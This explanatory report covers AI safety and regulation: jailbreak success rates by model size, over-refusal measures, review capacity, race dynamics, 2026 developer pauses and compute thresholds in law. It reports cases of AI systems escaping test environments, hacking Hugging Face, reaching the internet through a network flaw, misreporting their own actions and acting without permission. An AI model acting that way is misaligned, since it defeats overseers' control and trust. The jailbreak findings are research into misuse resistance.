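Such proofs are useful in aviation, where authorities require strong evidence before they approve software for safety-critical functions. The manufacturer Collins Aerospace wants verification to provide some of that evidence, and it supplied the competition's networks for estimating how long an aircraft part will last. The tools had to check properties such as whether the estimate stays stable when a few sensor readings shift by between 5% and 40%, and whether it stays within an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, and 17 of the properties turned out to be false.

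The networks that advise aircraft to turn have five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first studied them, some proofs took days or never finished. In a 2026 competition, three tools solved every problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. This isn't enough to certify an aircraft, which also needs working sensors and a sound list of properties to prove.

### Resistance to misuse

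Such proofs aren't yet possible for language models, so comparisons rely on tests. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models with up to 671 billion parameters. Pal then repeated the requests inside published prompts designed to get past refusals. The table shows the share of requests that each of eight of these models complied with, according to an automatic judge.

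| Model | Parameters | Direct requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion in total | 6.0% | 41.0% |

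Within both families, larger models resisted much better. Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral don't fit this pattern, which suggests that training matters too. Disguising the requests multiplied the odds of compliance by 6 to 18, regardless of model size. A test with direct requests therefore ranks models in nearly the right order but greatly understates how often each will comply with disguised ones.

The size effect may be smaller than it looks. The small models ran locally in a four-bit format and the large ones ran on companies' servers, so compression or hosting could explain part of the gap. The judge also agreed with a human reviewer less often on the models that complied most. When Pal subtracted every confused reply, one that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones.

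In other studies, larger models tended to fail less often. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 failed 71% of the time, while the 4-billion version never failed. For Gemma 3, the rates were 63% with 1 billion parameters and zero with 4 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between size and failure. This statistic measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. With so few models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12).

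*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that one type of jailbreak succeeded 33% of the time on a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% of the time on one from the same family with 32 billion. It attributes the weakness of many DeepSeek models partly to limited safety training. Pal also cites an earlier benchmark, HarmBench, whose results showed no link between size and resistance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

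Failure rates from different studies aren't comparable. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 failed 0%, 31% and 54% of the time in three of these studies. A 0% failure rate can also be misleading, because some models in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* often returned nothing, which prevents misuse but doesn't help a user with a legitimate question. Comparisons within each study are more informative, and on balance they suggest that the smallest models resist misuse less well than larger ones from the same family. The exceptions are large enough that a developer has to test the model it plans to use.

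A model can also fail by refusing too much. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between how often models refused sensitive survey questions and how often they refused harmless ones. Across 17 models, size did not predict this gap (Spearman correlation 0.169, p = 0.517). With so few models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.6. The test also covered only 29 sensitive and 47 harmless questions, all about values and opinions in the Middle East and North Africa, and models with between 1.9 and 32 billion parameters. In OLMo-3, the one family the team compared closely, the gap was 25 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 10 for the 7-billion one.

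### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs its own model can filter requests, suspend users and replace the model when someone finds a fault. It loses this control when it publishes the parameters. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters or train it further to weaken its refusals, and the company can't recall the copies.

This problem comes from publishing a model's weights, so it affects large open-weight models too. But small models make it more widespread, because far more people own a computer that can run and modify them. Running a model locally also protects the privacy of honest users, who may have good reason to keep medical or legal documents off a company's servers.

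### Specialised biological models

Some narrow models may be dangerous because of what they specialise in. Biological models learn from proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes models that predict the effects of mutations and design new proteins or genes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such models helped researchers develop vaccines and treatments. The review warns that similar abilities could help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

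Specialised biological models can be powerful without much compute. AlphaFold 2 took at most 8 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about 1% of the figure for Llama 3 8B. AlphaFold 2 is not itself a weapon, but it shows how much a specialised model can achieve with far less compute than a frontier model. This is why some rules have set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The team behind Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. But if the parameters are public, someone else could add such data later. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) noted the scarcity of research on the risks of such further training. Anyone trying to cause harm would still need materials and laboratory skill, so a model's score on a biological task doesn't measure the danger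 directly.

### How often a system fails and how much harm it does

The misuse studies measure how often a model complies, but not how much damage its answers would do. A very small model may comply readily but give useless instructions. The expected harm per attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the average damage from a success. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
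|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts that succeed | 50% | 10% |
| Average damage per success | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected damage per attempt | $500 | $2,000 |

The small model fails five times as often as the large one but does a quarter of the expected damage. It would do more expected damage than the large model only if a failure of the large model did less than five times as much damage as a failure of the small one.

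Expected damage also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the small model is open-weight and attracts 5,000 attempts, while the large one runs behind a monitored service and attracts 1,000. The expected damage is then $2.5 million for the small model and $2 million for the large one.

Rare disasters can account for most of the expected damage. If one in 10,000 successful misuses of the large model also caused $1 billion of damage, that would add 0.1 × 0.0001 × $1 billion = $10,000 to the expected damage per attempt, five times the original figure. A test with 400 requests would almost certainly miss an event that rare. The damage figures should also exclude harm that the person could have done just as easily with a search engine or another model.

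Accidental harm depends more on a system's job than on its size. The collision-avoidance networks have only 13,000 parameters, but a wrong instruction from one could contribute to a crash that kills hundreds of people. A mistake by a chatbot with a million times as many parameters may do little harm if the chatbot is only writing a poem.

### Tools instead of agents

Some researchers propose building narrow "tool" systems instead of general agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described a future in which many AI services with limited tasks together provide what people want from a general system. Anthony Aguirre, who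 heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would still allow powerful tools that lack that combination. A tool in this sense can be large, and a small language model with control of a computer would not qualify.

The main objection is that users connect narrow systems into broader ones. Suppose one program can read a company's private files but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read files. Neither can leak a document alone, but together they can if an employee connects them. Similarly, a model that only suggests commands becomes an agent when someone writes a short script to run each suggestion. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that competition encourages this, because a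 system that acts for itself is faster and more useful than one that waits for a person at every step.

The objection is much stronger for language models than for other narrow systems. Connecting a weather model to a protein model doesn't produce a general agent. A general-purpose language model is usually needed to interpret the user's request, choose the next step and pass results between programs. People who want to keep systems narrow therefore need to focus mostly on that model and its permissions. A company can enforce those permissions outside the model, for example with an account that can read files but can't send or delete them. It also has to test the connected system as a whole, because separate tests of the file reader and the message sender would not reveal the leak.

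## Review time, and what waiting costs a developer

A developer with a working model can release it at once or hold it back for checks. Review delays the release while rivals keep improving, whereas the guardrails described earlier use compute or reduce capability. How much a delay matters depends on how the developer uses the time, how far ahead it was, and whether its rivals wait too.

### What review time buys

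Review starts with tests of what the model can do, including things its developer hopes it can't do, such as breaking into a network. Outside evaluators then test it again, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason not to search thoroughly for faults. When anyone finds a fault, the developer has to correct it and repeat the earlier tests, since a correction can cause new problems. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company had to choose between making the model persist with hard tasks and making sure it didn't act without permission.

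A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few trusted users, which gives defenders time to prepare. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. If the attack had been practical, banks and governments would have had to replace software on many machines, and Anthropic couldn't have done that for them.

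| Step | What extra compute speeds up | What still takes people or calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Running many cases at once | Writing new tests and interpreting odd results |
| Outside evaluation | Repeating tests on more cases | Arranging access and forming an independent judgement |
| Correction and retesting | Retraining and rerunning old tests | Finding the cause and deciding what behaviour is acceptable |
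| Staged release | Scanning users' traffic for trouble | Waiting for users to meet rare situations |
| Preparation by defenders | Searching for flaws and drafting repairs | Installing repairs in thousands of organisations |

Extra compute helps most with work that can run in parallel. Epoch AI's test of 68 unsolved Erdős problems allows up to 72 hours per attempt. A single copy of a model could need 204 days to try them all, while 68 copies could finish in three days. Adding more copies wouldn't help, because the steps within each attempt have to run in order.

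Suppose a 60-day review consists of 20 days of automated tests followed by 40 days of work by people. Ten times the compute might cut the tests to two days and the whole review to 42, but even unlimited compute would not cut the review below 40 days.

Automated tests also create work for people. To show that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, testers need about 300,000 cases without a failure. Computers can run and score them, but someone has to check that the scoring program detects failures. Reading 1% of the transcripts at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person.

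### When people can't check as fast as AI writes

Some software companies already have more AI-written work than their staff can check. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers. Among the 564 active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

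AI may not account for all of that rise. The study's main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase from AI use. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 compared with 0.11). The share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. They commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later, and approved the rest of those they reviewed without comment.

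Developers reversed accepted changes no more often than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so most other companies would probably see a smaller speed-up.

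AI development shows signs of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Companies may review their private code more carefully.

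AI can help with review, but it hasn't solved the problem of volume. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests, while no more than 23% let it write review comments by itself. The study found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. The number of weeks a developer plans for reviewing a new model is therefore an incomplete measure of how closely it will be reviewed. If the amount of material doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, each part gets half as much attention in six weeks.

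### A model of a race

A developer with enough reviewers may still cut a review short because it expects a rival to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

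score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team raises its s by a tiny amount δ, its victories become safer, which is worth δ/n. But its chance of winning falls by δ/μ, and each victory it gives up to a rival costs it e × s. The gain and the loss balance when

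s = μ / (n × e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so gets less benefit from its own caution.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', similar reasoning gives s = c / (1 + (n − 1)e). Weak teams then take the biggest risks, since they can't win any other way. If each team also knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, because if it were any more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

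| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With e at 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing falls from 60% to 20%. Knowledge of rivals can sometimes reduce the risk too. With two teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everything, because a leader who can see that it is far ahead can be careful and still win. An extra team can also reduce the risk slightly when enmity is very low.

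Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner takes everything, that each team chooses its safety level once, that teams can't make agreements, and that safety only slows a team down. Today's AI companies often overtake one another, and many of them earn money at the same time, which should make the pressure to cut back on safety weaker than in the model.

The assumption that safety only slows a team down may also be wrong, because customers and recruits may prefer a careful company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. In the model, if this preference meant that each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, five teams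 that know nothing would raise s from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first column of the table, which would cut the risk from 60% to 20%. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that competition can also push standards down.

Another extension adds a regulator. If the regulator could make every team choose an s of at least 0.9, the risk could never exceed 10%, and a team could no longer overtake the leader by dropping below that level. The regulator would have to measure s, though, and nobody can yet measure the safety of a frontier model that precisely.

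### The price of waiting

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024. The median leader stayed at the top for about seven weeks. The next table compares those seven weeks with several possible delays. Its last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time for AI task length mentioned earlier.

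| Delay | Share of a seven-week lead | Growth in the leading models' task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 29% | 1.1-fold |
| Six weeks | 86% | 1.3-fold |
| 60 to 90 days | 122% to 184% | 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
| Six months | 370% | 3.2-fold |

If a company delayed a typical leading model by two weeks, the model would still lead for about five weeks. After a six-month review, it would probably never lead, unless it had been unusually far ahead or its rivals had waited too. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on the same index, so people might download something comparable before the review ended.

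The seven-week figure is only a rough guide. It is based on models rather than companies, and a company that replaces its own leading model stays in front. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, after working out that figure.

How far a review delays a developer depends on whether development continues during it. If a company trains its next model while reviewing the current one, a three-month review makes every release three months late, but the delay doesn't grow with each generation. Its newest product would handle tasks about 56% as long as its newest internal model could. If the company stopped all development for three months in each of three generations, it would end up nine months behind its original schedule, and the figure would fall to 18%.

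Losing first place harms a developer less than these figures suggest, because many customers don't need the best model and switching takes effort. Raman and colleagues found that most traffic on OpenRouter went to models near the top of the rankings, not just to the leader. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because the company wasn't sure how safe the model was. Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

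Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 despite both delays, in the largest stock market debut on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. When the company announced another delay on 30 November, its shares rose 15.9% in a day. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove investors liked the delay. Still, it suggests that waiting a few weeks doesn't ruin a leading company.

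The leading company faces new dangers before anyone else has studied them, while a company slightly behind can learn from the leader's mistakes. But if a careless rival takes the lead, one company's caution won't protect the public from the rival's model.

The company and the public may also disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $100 million a week, so that a six-week delay costs $600 million. If a serious failure would cause $200 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile for the public if it cuts the chance of failure by more than 0.3 percentage points. If courts would make the company pay only $10 billion of that, the delay would have to cut the chance by six points for the company to break even. These figures are invented, but the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's warning that misaligned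 agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy an unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. But from August, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed some of their work.

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
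| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models | Until it had further safeguards |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
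| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days |

The August pauses followed an incident in July, when an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI paused in September because an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, had exploited a network flaw on 20 September to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would do so only when it was confident that it had fixed the problem.

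GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model, "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without a user's permission. The review led OpenAI to cancel the planned launch of a finished product.

Amodei said Anthropic's November delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment (training that keeps a model's behaviour in line with human intentions) before it began the next model, and that the company would wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic wasn't trailing at the time either, as its Claude Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, topped Epoch AI's index in Globaia's chart of the data.

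Still, the delay is small compared with how much development has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make as much progress as it would have in about 21 months at the old speed.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when training starts. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October mentions a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Its length and purpose are harder to confirm. Sales continued throughout, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which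 projects qualify.

### The case for slowing together

In the race model, a team that becomes more careful alone loses ground. If every team raises its safety level, s, by 0.2, all their scores fall equally, the same team wins, and the result is safer. Coordination therefore offers a benefit that no company can get by waiting alone. It also gives each company a reason to cheat, since one that secretly kept its old safety level would gain on the others.

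Calls for coordination grew during 2026. An open letter by employees of leading AI companies asked the industry to prepare for the possibility of "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced development. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the attack on Hugging Face then made many people more alarmed. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence".

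Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that capabilities have advanced much faster since the summer and that risk prevention needs time to catch up. According to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), he thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to improve alignment. He also wants that time used for testing and for research into how models work internally. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

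Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a pace of progress, and those countries' governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. The first step matters most for detecting cheating, because evaluators could see whether a company was really waiting. Agreements between competitors could break American antitrust law, so the second step may need a government waiver.

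By the end of November he wanted legislation. One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. That is longer than a model usually stays in first place, by the median figures above, so few companies would accept the wait alone. If a law required it, no company would lose ground to another that the law covered. He would also let the government block training or release when a model reaches certain abilities without matching safeguards. A compute cap would instead forbid training above a fixed amount of computation. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar to his plan the same day, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and proof of safeguards before each further step.

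### The case against

Rivals outside an agreement to slow down would keep going. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two that bound only American companies could therefore erase their lead over Chinese companies. He opposes a complete stop partly for this reason and combines his plan with continued limits on chip exports to China. Those limits might preserve the lead for longer, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate.

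Waiting also delays the benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If the benefits were worth the same amount in each of the next 50 years, a one-year delay would lose 2% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than about two percentage points, though people who would die during that year might reasonably object to this calculation. The argument also depends on the extra time making AI safer, which Amodei expects but can't demonstrate.

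The American government has so far resisted. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's opposition, competition and the pursuit of profit among the main obstacles. The administration does not want to lose its advantage over China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the largest companies because smaller ones can't afford them. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up might have to close.

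Sacks's objection is strongest against rules that cover every model. Amodei presents his proposals as legislation for frontier AI, and a law that applied only above a high level of capability would exempt most of the small custom models that worry Sacks. Some safety advocates would reply that small models that people can download and alter need rules too, and Sacks's objection would apply to those rules.

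Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if developers do their jobs properly. If that is wrong, 60 to 90 days between models may be far too short. The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, eleven weeks after the first essay.

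## Compute thresholds and compute caps in law

Several governments have used training compute to identify the most powerful AI models, so that a law can apply only to them. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as testing a model or reporting accidents. A developer may cross the threshold as long as it accepts the duties. A *compute cap* forbids training above a set amount. The laws compared below all use thresholds, while caps exist only as proposals.

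### What developers have to count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, updated to 27 July 2026, still has that figure. A lower threshold comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

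For the higher threshold, a developer adds up all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the generation of private synthetic data, including examples the developer discards. It excludes testing and failed experiments that only taught the staff something, so a developer can't cross the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly. The count continues after release, so a model that starts below 10^25 FLOP can cross the threshold later if its developer keeps training it.

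Developers estimate their own training compute. The Commission expects them to do this before the main training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

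### A model with 70 billion parameters

By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a dense model with 70 billion parameters takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP for each trillion tokens of text. The model would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens. Qwen2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, was trained on 18 trillion tokens and stayed below the threshold.

The company might choose 22 trillion tokens to leave a margin, but the later stages count too.

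| Stage | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 22 trillion tokens | 9.24 × 10^24 | 9.24 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning in which the model writes 1 trillion tokens | 0.70 × 10^24 | 9.94 × 10^24 |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens of private training text, of which the company keeps a tenth | 0.14 × 10^24 | 1.008 × 10^25 |

Generating the discarded text takes the total over the threshold. If the company had generated only the text it kept, the total would have been 9.95 × 10^24. The simple formula also slightly underestimates compute. With an error of 6%, as for Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training would cross the threshold sooner, at about 22.5 trillion tokens.

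A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about five weeks on 8,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The Commission should therefore hear about the model well before it exists. The company can argue in its notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. That argument would be plausible in December 2026, since Grok 4 took 50 times as much compute. But the company has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The company can't get an exemption by promising good safeguards.

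Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about 8 trillion tokens of further training. The safety training described earlier used 4.4 million tokens, so most people who adapt a model are far below the limit.

### Small models and the lower threshold

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers many models that count as small by other measures, including Llama 3 8B. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another example has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so it falls below the threshold despite being the larger model.

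The Commission had first proposed a lower figure, 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that the models below 10^23 in its sample were research projects by universities and nonprofits, which it didn't think the Act should cover.

These rules don't cover narrow systems, however much compute they use. One example in the guidelines is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is not general-purpose because it can do only one kind of job. Systems that only play chess or transcribe speech are not general-purpose either.

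### The laws compared

The American laws start at a higher figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was lower, at 10^23, but still at least twelve times the computation used to train AlphaFold 2. The order also covered data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

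California then passed its own law, SB 53. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI rules, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article with one close to California's law.

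| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Test of developer size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, from guidelines | None | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | None | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
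| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The New York figures and starting date come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary of the final act. In Europe, developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

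Penalties differ more than the thresholds do. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's amended act allows at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

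### Just below and just above

The next table shows what changes when a general-purpose language model crosses each threshold. The European duties are those in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Position | Main duties |
|---|---|
| EU, between 10^23 and 10^25 | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
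| EU, above 10^25 | All of these, and also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California, below 10^26 | None under SB 53 |
| California, above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
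| California, above 10^26, revenue over $500 million | All of these, and also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and report regularly on risks from using models internally |

Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP adds more duties for a developer that gives its model away than for one that doesn't. Below the threshold, a model under a truly open licence is exempt from the two documentation duties, and a foreign developer needs no representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. Above the threshold, none of these exemptions apply.

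Under California's SB 53, crossing the compute threshold changes little for a developer with modest revenue. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use them against a smaller company that fails to report an incident. The state can't ban a model under the law either, but a large developer must describe how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and then follow that description.

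### Whether developers stay below the thresholds

A legal duty that begins at a fixed compute threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it, but direct evidence that they do so is lacking. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which suggests that the leading companies don't avoid it.

Some well-known models fall below a legal compute threshold for reasons that may have nothing to do with the law. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with too little compute to count as a frontier model in California or New York. OpenAI released it the month before California enacted SB 53, and better training methods explain the smaller training run. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B fall below the European threshold of 10^25. Their Chinese developers had limited access to advanced chips, which would also limit training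 compute.

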